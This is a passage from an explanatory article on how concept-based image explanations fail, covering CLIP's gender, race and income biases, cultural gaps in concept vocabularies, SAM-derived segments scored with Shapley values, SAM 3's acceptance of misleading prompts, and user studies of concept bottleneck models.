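All these figures depend partly on the test photos. When Hirota and colleagues blacked out a random 10% of the objects in their photos, the measured gender bias of one CLIP model changed by an average of 16.6%, although the people looked the same.

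### Race and age

The caption data also links race with crime. Girrbach and colleagues searched LAION-400M for captions with any of 63 crime-related words. Compared with their overall share of the dataset, people who looked Middle Eastern appeared 206% more often in the matching images and Black people 51% more often, while white people appeared 22% less often. The race labels are uncertain, since even two human annotators agreed only moderately.

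By Bayes' rule, these figures also give the ratio between how common crime words are for each group and how common they are in the labelled data overall. The ratio is 3.06 for people who looked Middle Eastern and 0.78 for white people. If we treat the crime words as a single text, the formula for CLIP's ideal score predicts a gap of log(3.06/0.78) = 1.37 between the two groups, or about 0.014 as a cosine, which is almost the same as in the invented example with nurses. This is only a prediction, though. Girrbach and colleagues tried to trace racial bias from the captions to the trained models, but the results were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white.

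Measurements of the encoders don't always match human stereotypes. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested whether 131 CLIP models associate social groups with pleasant or unpleasant things. The training dataset had a significant effect on the results, but the model's size and design did not. Models trained on data selected by a neural network (DFN) showed the strongest associations. Yet models trained on the largest DFN dataset were among the best at recognising blond hair in the study by Sarridis and colleagues, so doing well on one test of bias doesn't guarantee doing well on another.

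The direction of the bias also depended on what the faces were compared with. When Ghate and colleagues compared photos of faces with pleasant and unpleasant pictures, white faces were on average closer to the pleasant ones than Black faces were, as in tests of human bias. When they used pleasant and unpleasant words instead, which is closer to how CLIP computes a concept score, Black faces were on average closer to the pleasant ones. Older faces were also closer to pleasant words than younger faces. The results varied widely between models, so these averages don't show the direction of the bias in any particular concept extractor.

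## When do explanations fail across cultures and incomes?

Culture and income affect what people's homes, tools and clothes look like, so they can distort explanations even of photos with nobody in them. This can happen in three ways:

- The extractor misses a concept because it looks different elsewhere, such as a stove made of stones around a fire.
- The vocabulary lacks a local concept, so the explanation uses the nearest available one, which is often Western.
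- The explanation contains a word that is irrelevant or demeaning.

Researchers have found irrelevant words in actual explanations. The studies below on missed objects and missing words measured encoders, chat models and datasets, so any conclusion about explanations drawn from them is an inference.

### Stoves, toothbrushes and chickens

Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, tested CLIP on Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 household photos from 63 countries on which later encoders have also been tested. Each photo is labelled with a topic, such as "toothbrush", and the household's monthly income in dollars, adjusted for local prices. After removing subjective topics such as "most loved item", they split the photos into four income groups of about equal size. Households in the poorest group have at most $195 a month, and those in the richest have more than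 $2,000.

For each topic, they ranked all the photos by CLIP's score for the topic's name and selected the top N, where N is the number of photos of that topic. A group's recall is the share of its photos of the topic that were selected.

| Topic | Poorest | Lower middle | Upper middle | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | 5.9% | 41.6% | 72.5% | 76.7% |
| Toothbrush | 17.0% | 37.3% | 65.5% | 64.4% |
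| Toilet paper | 7.3% | 36.7% | 69.9% | 86.5% |
| Chickens | 60.5% | 63.6% | 75.0% | 66.7% |

Across all topics, CLIP missed 86.5% of the photos from the poorest group. Of the 199 topics with photos from every group, 137 showed a similar pattern. The gap for chickens is small, presumably because chickens, unlike stoves, look much the same everywhere.

Seven of the ten countries with the lowest recall are African countries with low average incomes. But the data can't fully separate country from income, because most European households are in the two richer income groups and about half of the African households are in the two poorer ones. Some countries are also barely covered. For example, all 45 Canadian photos come from one home.

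These results are for the encoder, but the same cosine serves as a concept score. The average cosine between a photo and its topic was 0.233 in the poorest group and 0.256 in the richest. This gap of 0.023 is larger than the 0.014 gap in the invented nurse example. If it held for "stove", and a CBM divided the scores by a standard deviation of 0.02, as in that example, a stove in a poor home would score 1.15 lower than one in a rich home. The explanation might then list "NOT a stove" for a photo that shows one. The study didn't build a CBM, so it didn't measure how often this happens.

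### Newer encoders still have the gap

The recall figures come from a small, early version of CLIP, but SigLIP 2, from February 2025, has an income gap too. Tschannen and colleagues matched 96 Dollar Street topics to ImageNet classes and tested the models on the 21,000 photos in those topics. Accuracy ranged from 50.5% to 57.2% across versions. The difference between the income levels with the highest and lowest accuracy was 28 to 33 points, compared with 29 to 32 points for the original SigLIP models. The gap is still large, but these numbers don't show how much has changed since 2023 because accuracy and recall are different measures.

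The same SigLIP 2 models were 91% to 96% accurate on GeoDE, the photos of everyday objects from six world regions. *GeoDiv* (2026) rated how strongly images reflect the culture of the country they represent, from 1 ("highly globalized") to 4 ("strongly localized"). GeoDE's photos averaged only 1.87, compared with 3.28 for pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. A model can therefore do well on GeoDE by recognising objects that look similar in many countries, even if it doesn't recognise local ones.

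### Some low scores are correct

In Dollar Street, some photos with the topic "toilet paper" show grass, leaves or newspaper. CLIP correctly gives these photos a low score for "toilet paper", because they don't show any.

Dollar Street's topic names may often not match the objects in its photos. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, identified the object in each photo and compared it with the topic name. On average, 38% of a topic's photos didn't match. For example, the "refrigerator" topic includes clay pots and cooler boxes, and "bed" includes straw mats. The figure is uncertain because the object names came from captions by the CLIP-based chat model LLaVA, which may have misidentified unfamiliar objects, although the researchers corrected 1,458 names by hand.

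The income gap therefore reflects both wrong concept scores and missing concepts. CLIP may fail to recognise an unusual stove, which makes the concept score wrong. When it correctly gives a clay pot a low score for "refrigerator", an explanation still needs "clay pot" in its vocabulary to describe the photo.

### When the vocabulary has no word for it

A CBM can only use the concepts it was given. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CLIP scores a photo of a straw sleeping mat as follows:

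| Concept | Cosine | In the vocabulary? |
|---|---|---|
| straw mat | 0.29 | no |
| rug | 0.26 | yes |
| bed | 0.23 | yes |

The explanation will probably mention a rug. CLIP ranked the three concepts correctly, but the explanation still misdescribes the home.

Nwatu, Bai and colleagues searched the class lists of seven image datasets for the 100 rarest objects in their relabelled version of Dollar Street, such as calabashes and earthen pots. GeoDE had none of them, ImageNet had 8, and Open Images, with almost 20,000 classes, had 61. They did not find 34 of the objects in any list, although some may appear under other names.

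In a label-free CBM, a language model proposes concepts for each class, so the concept vocabulary depends on the class list. If "calabash" isn't a class, it can enter the vocabulary only if the language model proposes it as a concept for another class. This makes gaps in the vocabulary likely, but none of these studies checked for them.

The language model can add its own cultural bias. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors that language models produce with and without a named culture in the prompt. Without one, the metaphors for death were closer to the American ones than to the Chinese or Indian ones. The metaphors for family showed no such bias, and those for success were closer to the Japanese ones than to the American ones. Metaphors for death are very different from visible features of a kitchen, but if concept vocabularies are similarly uneven, an auditor would have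 to check them topic by topic.

### Does the language of training matter?

In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) examined how language affects the way chat models interpret images. They measured Western bias as performance on Western examples divided by performance on East Asian ones, so 1 means no bias. More than 90% of the existing models they tested had a Western bias on each task.

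To find a cause, they trained their own models with the same CLIP image encoder but different language models. Llama 2 was trained mostly on English text, and Baichuan 2 on a balanced mix of English and Chinese. Each had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text.

When questions about photos from English- and Chinese-speaking countries were in Chinese, the bias was 1.50 with Llama 2 and 1.17 with Baichuan 2. The bias with Baichuan 2 was 1.45 when the questions were in English, so asking in Chinese helped mainly when the model had learned from plenty of Chinese text.

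They also asked the models which emotion a painting evokes. For paintings that English speakers found positive and Chinese speakers negative, or the reverse, the bias fell from 2.47 to 1.23 with Chinese prompts and from 3.45 to 2.71 with English prompts.

Since the image encoder was the same, much of the bias must come from the language model. The bias ratio can also fall because a model gets worse on Western examples, so a lower ratio doesn't by itself mean better answers about East Asian photos.

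The study didn't test concept scores, and CLIP doesn't contain a chat model. But the study's results matter for explanations if a chat model writes the vocabulary or judges which concepts are present, as GPT-4o did in the test by Jeon and colleagues. A judge with a Western bias could miss the same errors as the extractor. Improving the encoder wouldn't solve this. *CultureCLIP* (2025) tries to teach CLIP cultural concepts with synthetic images and captions. This might improve the score for "straw mat" but wouldn't add the term to a vocabulary.

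### Why "ethiopian" explains a parrot

The African grey is a parrot with a grey body, a white face and a red-and-black tail. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025), the top concepts in the system's explanation of the African grey class included "ethiopian", "tanzania", "purple" and "blue".

They trace these to associations with the words "african" and "grey". The way their system works shows how such associations get in. It uses a small network to translate a classifier's image features into the vector space of a text encoder. The network learns from photos and class names alone, and the concepts are the 20,000 most common English words. The contribution of concept j to class i is

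(f · c(j)) × (c(j) · u(i))

where f is the translated image, c(j) is the vector for the concept's word and u(i) is the vector for the class name. The first factor is the concept score and the second is the weight. Training moves f toward the name of the class that the classifier predicts. If f reached u(i) exactly, the contribution would be (c(j) · u(i))², which doesn't depend on the photo at all. The explanation would simply list the words most closely related to "african grey". In practice f doesn't match the class name exactly, so the photo still has some influence.

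The same thing happens with "drake", a male duck. Its concepts include "Rihanna" and "lyric" because the text encoder associates the word more strongly with the musician Drake than with the bird.

*Semantically-Prompted Language Models Improve Visual Descriptions* (2023) quotes a dictionary definition confirming that the parrot comes from Africa, but nobody can check that in a photo, and "ethiopian" usually describes people. Giving a nationality as a reason for recognising an animal can be insulting even if the prediction is right. Sammani and colleagues also warn of other ethically concerning associations, such as sexual terms for "cock".

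They argue that the wrong associations account for only about 0.01% of the class score. This isn't very reassuring, because the average share among 20,000 concepts is 0.005%, so even the top concepts can have tiny shares. Removing "ethiopian" would hardly affect the prediction, but users still see it at the top of the list.

The problem was much less severe with the label-free CBM's vocabulary, which a language model wrote for ImageNet. However, the common words gave higher class accuracy than concepts written by a language model (82.6% compared with 80.3% for one network), so class accuracy is a poor guide to this problem too.

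Sammani and colleagues say that CLIP-based CBMs have the problem too, and the concept lists in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* support this. The top concepts for "hammerhead" include "a sandpiper", which is a bird, and those for "hognose snake" include "a grouse" and "a snake charmer". The snake charmer probably comes from an association between words or captions, and it adds a cultural stereotype to the explanation of a reptile. These examples come directly from explanations, but they cover only animals, so they don't show how often similar words appear in explanations of photos of people.

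### Can one vocabulary serve everyone?

The main argument for a shared vocabulary is that it allows comparison. If explanations use "bed" in one country and "charpai", a type of Nepali bed, in another, an auditor can't easily tell whether the model works differently in the two countries or the explanations just use different words.

Separate vocabularies would also require someone to decide which culture each user belongs to. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises tests of language models for equating countries with cultures and assuming that people within a culture agree. A vocabulary for each country could easily repeat both mistakes.

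A shared vocabulary can describe objects by function instead of using Western names. In their 2025 study, Nwatu and colleagues tried this with prompts such as "object that provides a place to sleep", which fits a bed, a charpai or a straw mat. The recall gap between richer and poorer households narrowed by a median of 6 points for CLIP and 11 points for SigLIP 2, but overall recall fell. Searching for an object that cleans dishes, for example, returned photos of dishes. Prompts that combined the name with the function almost eliminated the relationship between income and CLIP score, with slightly lower recall for richer households. Functions are also less specific as explanations, because a user who reads "a place to sleep" can't tell whether the model recognised a mattress or a mat.

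The argument for local vocabularies is that some concepts don't translate. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (2025) uses the term "cultural vacancy" for a concept that has no equivalent in another culture. Even a shared word can mean different things. People who took photos for GeoDE didn't always think of their own cooking appliance as a "stove" until the organisers clarified the definition, according to the 2023 study of Dollar Street. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (2026) finds cultural differences in how people draw concepts, and cautions that how universal a concept seems can depend on how researchers measure it. Emotional concepts such as "peaceful" may have no single correct score, as the paintings that drew opposite reactions show.

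One large vocabulary that includes local terms seems better than a separate vocabulary for each country. It keeps the scores comparable, and an explanation can pair a local name with a function, as in "charpai, a place to sleep". Every user sees both the name and the function, so nobody has to guess the user's culture.

But adding words can make the vocabulary look inclusive without changing the explanations. If few of the training photos show a charpai, a label-free CBM may filter the word out again or give it a weight of zero.

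People from the cultures concerned would have to judge whether the result is any better, but none of the studies discussed here asked them to judge a concept-based explanation. The closest is a check in the 2025 study, in which 21 people from seven countries judged whether descriptions of function fitted household photos and accepted 90% of the descriptions. The check is useful for catching obvious mistakes, but three people per country are too few to show whether a whole culture would accept the wording.

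## What goes wrong when image segments from SAM serve as concepts?

An explanation can avoid the vocabulary problem by showing parts of the photo instead of words. SAM can outline a charpai without a name for it, because it learned from unnamed outlines. Users see the highlighted object and name it themselves. But the explanation can highlight only what SAM has outlined, so it depends on where SAM places the boundaries.

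### Explain Any Concept

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Explain Any Concept*, were the first to build explanations from SAM's segments. Their method explains one prediction of an existing classifier at a time:

1. SAM divides the image into segments, and each segment counts as a concept.
2. The method covers up random combinations of segments and records the classifier's output each time. From these records it trains a surrogate, a small network that predicts the output from a list of the visible segments. The surrogate reuses the classifier's last layer, and every image needs a new one.
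3. The method uses the surrogate to estimate each segment's Shapley value and shows the user the segments with the highest values.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the n segments. The winnings, u(S), are the probability of the predicted class when only the segments in the set S are visible. The Shapley value of segment i is

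φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S) ]

where |S| is the number of segments in S and the sum runs over all sets that don't contain i. This is the same as uncovering the segments one by one in every possible order and averaging how much the probability changes when segment i appears. The values add up to the difference between the full image and the fully covered one.

In an invented example, SAM divides a photo of a gull into two segments, the bird and the beach. The probability of "gull" is 0 with both covered, 0.5 with only the bird visible, 0.3 with only the beach visible, and 0.9 for the full photo.

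| Order of uncovering | Bird adds | Beach adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bird first | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Beach first | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Each extra segment doubles the number of possible sets of segments, so Sun and colleagues sample the sets at random. With 50,000 samples, the original classifier took more than 24 hours per image, while the surrogate took about four minutes.

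Explain Any Concept tested its method by uncovering segments in order of importance and measuring how quickly the probability of the predicted class rose. On ImageNet, the method scored 83.4 out of 100, compared with 76.6 for LIME, the best older method. The reverse test covers the most important segments first, so a lower score is better. The lead there was smaller, at 23.8 compared with 25.3.

SAM accounts for only part of this improvement. The older methods used superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and they also scored segments differently from the new method. When Sun and colleagues replaced their surrogate with a plain linear one, the score in the uncovering test fell from 81.8 to 78.1 on ImageNet and from 87.1 to 74.9 on COCO, another set of everyday photos.

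Six graduate students also judged explanations for 200 images. Three students saw each image and chose the most understandable of eight explanations. At least two of the three agreed on 184 images, and they preferred Explain Any Concept on 137 of those. But SAM's outlines follow the edges of objects, so a highlighted segment can look sensible even if the classifier made little use of it.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that bad segments can lead to bad explanations, and that SAM seemed to perform worse on some other kinds of images. The method also treats each image separately, so it can show that the beach mattered in one photo, but not whether the classifier relies on beaches in general.

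### The same classifier with different segments

Suppose SAM divides the gull photo differently while the classifier stays the same. The classifier outputs a probability of 0.3 from the head alone or the body alone, and 0.6 from either of them together with the beach.

| What SAM outlines | Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Bird, beach | bird 0.55, beach 0.35 |
| Head, body, beach | head 0.28, body 0.28, beach 0.33 |
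| Body, beach (head missed) | body 0.25, beach 0.35 |
| Bird and beach as one segment | 0.90 |

If SAM splits the bird into several segments, the beach becomes the top-ranked segment, although the classifier relies on the beach no more than before. If SAM misses the head, so that it stays visible throughout, the segments' values add up to only 0.6. The other 0.3 is already present when every segment is hidden, so no segment gets credit for it. If SAM merges the bird with the beach, the explanation can't show which of them mattered.

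An image can often be divided in more than one correct way. A click on a shirt could refer to the shirt or to the person wearing it, so Mintun and colleagues designed SAM to return up to three nested outlines per click. An explanation may therefore rank the bird above the beach, or the beach above the bird, because of a setting that has nothing to do with the classifier.

SAM is most likely to miss small parts. When Mintun and colleagues compared its automatic outlines with objects that people had annotated, average recall was 86.9% for large objects and 45.5% for small ones. An object counts as found only if the outlines overlap well enough. Recall was slightly higher for rare kinds of objects (65.8%) than for frequent ones (59.1%), so unlike CLIP, SAM doesn't seem to do worse on things that people seldom write about.

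In another of their checks, professional annotators corrected about 50,000 automatic outlines, and 94% of the originals overlapped with the corrected version by more than 90%. Because the annotators were improving existing outlines, this figure doesn't account for objects that SAM had missed.

Covering a segment can also add information. If the method covers the gull, it leaves a gull-shaped hole in the beach. A classifier might recognise the shape, and the method would then attribute the effect of the bird's silhouette to the beach.

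### Finding the same part in many photos

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduces HU-MCD, a method that looks for concepts that recur across a whole class. SAM divides 400 training photos of the class into the finest segments it can produce, and HU-MCD ignores those that cover less than 1% of their photo. The classifier turns each remaining segment into a feature vector, and a clustering algorithm groups segments with similar vectors. Each group becomes a concept, which users see as a set of typical examples.

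To reduce the problem with holes, HU-MCD tries to keep covered pixels out of the classifier's calculations instead of painting them a uniform colour. It also shrinks the outlines of large segments so that a background segment reveals less of the object's shape.

SAM also affects the number of concepts, because HU-MCD sets the number of groups to the average number of segments per photo. According to the paper's supplement, groups of 50 or fewer segments don't count as concepts. An object that appears once in each of 40 photos therefore can't become a concept of its own, however much it matters for those photos.

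HU-MCD doesn't need a surrogate or Shapley values. It splits the classifier's feature vector h into one part for each of the m concepts and a remainder. Leaving out the constant, the total for a class with weights w is then

w · h = w · h(1) + w · h(2) + … + w · h(m) + w · h(rest)

The remainder makes HU-MCD more informative than Explain Any Concept about how much the concepts miss, although it doesn't identify what they miss. In the example that Grobrügge and colleagues use to introduce the method, the concepts have a completeness of 0.66, so about a third of what the classifier uses for the class lies outside all of them.

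In the human study, 41 people saw a photo with one highlighted region and chose which of five concepts it belonged to. The two older methods were ACE, which clusters superpixels, and MCD, which finds concepts in the network's features without segmenting the image.

| Method | Correct choices | Concepts that people found recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% |
| ACE | 43% | 46% |
| MCD | 31% | 50% |

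Guessing would give 20%. SAM clearly makes the concepts easier to tell apart, though people still couldn't recognise a third of them. The study used only ten classes and tested whether people understood the concepts rather than whether the classifier used them. In a separate test on 500 photos, covering the concepts that HU-MCD ranked highest reduced the classifier's accuracy faster than covering those ranked highest by the other methods.

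HU-MCD can also uncover shortcuts. One of its concepts for the tailed frog was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frog in photos.

### Adding names with CLIP

Neither of these methods names its segments. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, get names from CLIP. Their SEG-MIL-CBM is a new classifier, not an explanation of an existing one. For most datasets, CLIP first picks the 32 concepts that best fit the whole image. Grounding DINO draws boxes for them, SAM outlines the object in each box, and CLIP scores every segment against the full vocabulary. The classifier learns its own concept scores for the segments, with CLIP's as a guide, and computes

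total for class y = Σ α(i,y) · g(i,y)

where g(i,y) is the class total that a CBM would compute from segment i alone, and α(i,y) is a learned weight for that segment. The weights for each class add up to 1. Each term is the contribution of one segment, which the explanation can break down further into concepts.

In this design, CLIP's errors can also affect SAM's outlines. If CLIP doesn't recognise an unusual stove, "stove" may not be among the 32 concepts, and SAM may not get a box for it. Eisenberg and colleagues also discard outlines that cover more than half of the image, which could remove the main object in a close-up.

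Separating objects from their surroundings helps against some shortcuts. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photos of land or water, most training photos show water birds on water and land birds on land. SEG-MIL-CBM was 72.0% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 54.6% for a label-free CBM and 60.0% for an ordinary network. However, its average accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 97.3% for the ordinary network.

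CLIP's guidance contributed little to this result. When Eisenberg and colleagues trained a version without it, accuracy on the worst combination was 72.0%, about the same as the full model's 71.3% in that experiment. This fits the earlier finding that a CBM can be accurate without meaningful concepts.

The regions in the explanations are also more reliable than the names. Keeping only the segment with the largest contribution preserved the model's prediction for 90.5% of bird photos, compared with 68.2% for a random segment. To check the names, Eisenberg and colleagues translated the concepts into the bird dataset's attributes. Only 26% of the five highest-ranked attributes matched those that human annotators had marked in the photo, compared with 10% of random attributes. The translation was rough and covered fewer than half of the dataset's attributes, but the result suggests many of the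 names are wrong.

Class accuracy is a weak indicator of segment quality. *DCBM* (2024) describes another CBM that uses image regions as concepts. Eisenberg and colleagues list its ImageNet accuracy as 70.4% with regions from SAM 2, 69.7% with Grounding DINO and 70.5% with Mask R-CNN, an older segmentation model.

### Texture, lighting and diffuse findings

A segment that outlines a zebra contains its stripes, shape and colour. Covering the segment removes all three, so its Shapley value can't show that the stripes mattered rather than the shape or colour. HU-MCD could in principle group striped segments from different photos. But *ConceptScope* (2025) reports that HU-MCD struggles with textures, colours and subtypes of objects, and tends to find concepts such as "airplane tail" and "sky" rather than "military aircraft". *ConceptScope* presents a competing method, so an independent test would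 be stronger evidence.

Lighting should be even harder because it affects the whole image. A classifier might recognise wolves partly by the dim light at dusk, but no segment contains only the light. Explain Any Concept would have to divide the light's effect among the wolf, the trees and the snow. None of these studies tested this.

Many medical findings have no sharp edge for SAM to follow. The blue-whitish veil in a melanoma, for example, can fade into the surrounding skin. *Inspiring the Next Generation of Segment Anything Models* (2024) counts lesions among the context-dependent concepts, which are recognisable only in relation to their surroundings, and notes that existing methods for such concepts often rely on specialised models. *Enhancing Skin Disease Diagnosis* (2024) nevertheless uses SAM to find concepts in skin images, and argues that SAM generalises well because its training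 set is huge. But that training set consists of photographs, and Sun and colleagues' preliminary tests suggest that SAM works better on some kinds of image than on others.

### Does SAM outline everyone equally well?

SAM's training photos are more geographically diverse than those in older segmentation datasets, but they are still unevenly distributed. Mintun and colleagues estimate that 49.8% come from Europe, 36.2% from Asia and Oceania, 7.7% from North America and 2.8% from Africa. Low-income countries account for 0.9%. SAM found about 100 segments per photo in every region, but similar counts don't show that the outlines were equally good.

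They also tested how well SAM outlines people after one or three simulated clicks, measured by average overlap with the correct outline. Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues later reported a similar test for SAM 2, but they used different data and a different measure, so the table's scores for the two models aren't comparable.

| Model | Group | One click | Three clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | Masculine presentation | 55.7 | 90.1 |
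| SAM | Feminine presentation | 54.4 | 90.4 |
| SAM | Young | 54.2 | 91.2 |
| SAM | Middle-aged | 54.5 | 90.2 |
| SAM | Older | 62.9 | 92.6 |
| SAM | Lightest skin tone | 52.9 | 91.0 |
| SAM | Darkest skin tone | 56.7 | 91.2 |
| SAM 2 | Men | 81.9 | 95.1 |
| SAM 2 | Women | 75.1 | 94.1 |

For the original SAM, the differences by gender presentation and skin tone were not significant. After one click, it outlined older people somewhat better than middle-aged people, but the estimate for older people is imprecise. For SAM 2, the gap between men and women is 6.8 points after one click and one point after three.

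Mintun and colleagues did find an indication of bias by gender presentation when SAM outlined clothing instead of people. This may matter more for explanations, because neckties and blouses are parts that an explanation might highlight. They also warn that biases may arise when SAM is part of a larger system, as it is in all the methods above.

Explanation methods usually run SAM automatically, so nobody adds a second or third click. Explain Any Concept and HU-MCD use SAM to segment the whole image, treating each point of a regular grid as a single click. The one-click scores are therefore a better guide to these methods than the three-click scores, though not an exact one. Several grid points usually fall on the same person, so a later point may produce the outline that an earlier one missed. But SAM keeps only the outlines it rates as reliable, and if those ratings are lower for one group,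 it will discard more of that group's outlines. None of the studies measured the gap in automatic use.

SEG-MIL-CBM prompts SAM with boxes instead of clicks, and a box makes it clearer which object to outline. But even accurate boxes don't guarantee equal results. In *An Empirical Study on the Fairness of Foundation Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used SAM to outline organs in MRI and CT scans of 1,056 healthy volunteers, prompting it with boxes or centre points taken from the correct outlines. They measured the Dice score, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect match scores 1.

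| Group | Liver | Kidney | Spleen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.900 | 0.896 | 0.851 |
| Women | 0.856 | 0.886 | 0.820 |
| Age 20 to 30 | 0.853 | 0.883 | 0.805 |
| Age 50 to 60 | 0.900 | 0.897 | 0.873 |
| Underweight | 0.803 | 0.870 | 0.778 |
| Healthy weight | 0.859 | 0.885 | 0.817 |
| Overweight | 0.911 | 0.902 | 0.870 |

The differences by sex, age and body mass index were statistically significant for all three organs. nnU-Net, a network that Li and colleagues trained on similar scans, did better on women's kidneys and spleens than on men's, so women's organs don't seem to be harder to outline in general. A version of SAM trained on medical images had smaller gaps between men and women for these three organs, but it was less accurate.

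If two outlines have the same area, a Dice score of 0.8 means that a fifth of the organ lies outside SAM's outline. An explanation that used SAM's outline of a liver couldn't attribute a finding in that fifth to the liver segment. In this data, that would happen more often for underweight patients than for overweight ones. But Li and colleagues tested only the outlines, so how often these errors would change an explanation is unknown.

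### SAM 3 and misleading words

Because SAM 3 takes words as prompts, it can also accurately outline an object that doesn't match the concept in the prompt. Carion and colleagues built a presence score into the model that is meant to prevent this.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, tested this with a benchmark called CAFE. They had AI models edit photos so that an object kept its shape and position but looked misleading, and then had people check the results. Only 2,146 of 48,423 edited images passed. There are three kinds of edits:

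- A new surface pattern, such as giraffe markings on a suitcase. The misleading prompt is "giraffe".
- A new background, such as snow around a teddy bear. The misleading prompt is "polar bear".
- A new material, such as an aeroplane made of cloud. The misleading prompt is "real airplane".

The table shows how often each system accepted the misleading prompt. Grounded SAM 2 uses Grounding DINO to find a box and SAM 2 to outline what is in it.

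| Edit | Images | SAM 3 | SAM 3 with GPT-5.5 | Grounded SAM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 1,111 | 10.3% | 8.1% | 90.5% |
| Background | 593 | 7.9% | 12.0% | 98.1% |
| Material | 442 | 66.3% | 29.2% | 99.3% |
| All | 2,146 | 21.2% | 13.5% | 94.5% |

SAM 3 handles misleading patterns and backgrounds fairly well, but it outlines the object for most of the misleading prompts about materials. For 37.8% of the images with a new material, it outlined the object for the wrong phrase but not for the right one.

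When SAM 3 accepted a misleading prompt, it nearly always outlined the edited object, usually accurately, so a precise outline is no evidence that the prompt names the object correctly.

SEG-MIL-CBM may have the same problem as Grounded SAM 2, since it also uses Grounding DINO to propose boxes for SAM. But CLIP then scores each segment, so even if Grounding DINO labels the teddy bear "polar bear", the explanation may call it something else. CLIP probably wouldn't correct the name, though, because its scores depend heavily on context.

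The 66.3% probably overstates the problem for concept-based explanations. Liang and colleagues added words such as "real", "living" and "functional" to the material prompts, because people might reasonably call a cloud shaped like an aeroplane an "airplane". The word "real" may have had too little effect on SAM 3's output, and a concept vocabulary would rarely contain "real airplane". The rates for surfaces and backgrounds are more relevant, although CAFE's images are deliberately misleading, so ordinary photos should cause fewer errors.

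Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which GPT-5.5, a chat model that can interpret images, runs SAM 3, inspects the outlines and decides whether to accept them. This more than halved the errors on materials but increased those on backgrounds. Nearly half of the increase came from outlines that were not on the edited object. One possible reason is that GPT-5.5 can take up to ten steps per prompt, which gives it more chances to find something that seems to fit.

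## Do users notice when a concept explanation is wrong?

Anyone who looks at the crow on the beach can see that its wings are black and reject an explanation that lists "NOT black wings". If users did this reliably, they would catch many of the errors described so far. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use a CBM's concepts when some are wrong.

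### A test with emails and birds

Each of their 705 participants sorted ten items into two classes. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. Emails are familiar, but whether one has an "operational tone" is partly a matter of opinion. In the other study, 342 people judged whether photos showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Few people can tell these species apart, but most can see whether a bird has a striped chest.

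Participants got one of four levels of support: none, the CBM's predicted class, the class plus six concepts marked as detected or not detected, or the same display with concepts they could switch on and off to see whether the prediction changed. The CBM was right about eight of the ten items. Participants got no feedback on whether their answers were correct.

| Support | Emails, accuracy | Birds, accuracy | Birds, CBM right | Birds, CBM wrong |
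|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Class only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Class and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Class and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures follow from the other columns and could be off by about five points because of rounding.

Concepts helped compared with no support, but neither study found that people shown concepts were significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the predicted class.

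The items that the CBM got wrong can show over-reliance because there were only two classes, so anyone who misclassified one of these items gave the same answer as the CBM. For emails, people who saw only the class gave the CBM's wrong answer 45% of the time, compared with 32% for those who also saw fixed concepts, a difference that was only just significant. For birds, the CBM's wrong answers seem to have misled people whether or not they saw concepts, though none of the differences in the last column was significant.

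The most direct evidence comes from the participants who could adjust the concepts. In the bird study, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. In the email study, the rates were 22% and 9%. So people were more likely to change a concept when it was wrong, but they left most of the errors in place. Some may have noticed an error without correcting it, although the email instructions asked them to correct the concepts even when they agreed with the predicted class. About a third of these participants in each study never changed anything. The rest corrected roughly half of the wrong bird concepts.

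Participants classified birds more accurately when they had changed at least one concept (88%) than when they hadn't (79%). Changing concepts made no difference for emails. Participants who make the effort to change a concept may also classify more carefully, which could explain part of the gain for birds, though Bogani and colleagues doubt that it explains all of it.

These conditions were favourable for noticing errors. There were only six concepts, the instructions warned that the system makes mistakes, and the most accurate participants won a bonus. Bogani and colleagues also picked bird photos in which all six concepts were clearly visible, so the study didn't cover cases where a model detects a part that is out of view. Their CBM used CLIP's image encoder but learned the concepts from human labels.

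Wrong concepts may also make people distrust a correct prediction. In an exploratory analysis of birds that the CBM classified correctly, each wrong concept multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.72 among people who could not adjust the concepts. At that rate, one wrong concept would lower the share of right answers from 90% to about 87%. People who could adjust the concepts showed no such drop. The effect differed significantly between the two groups, but it was not significant within either group, and no photo had more than two wrong concepts.

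### How many concepts can people check?

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested lists of more than six concepts on 125 people. Participants marked which concepts were present in a photo and guessed which of four classes a model had predicted. A comparison group saw example photos for each class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per photo | Present concepts recognised | Model's prediction guessed |
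|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
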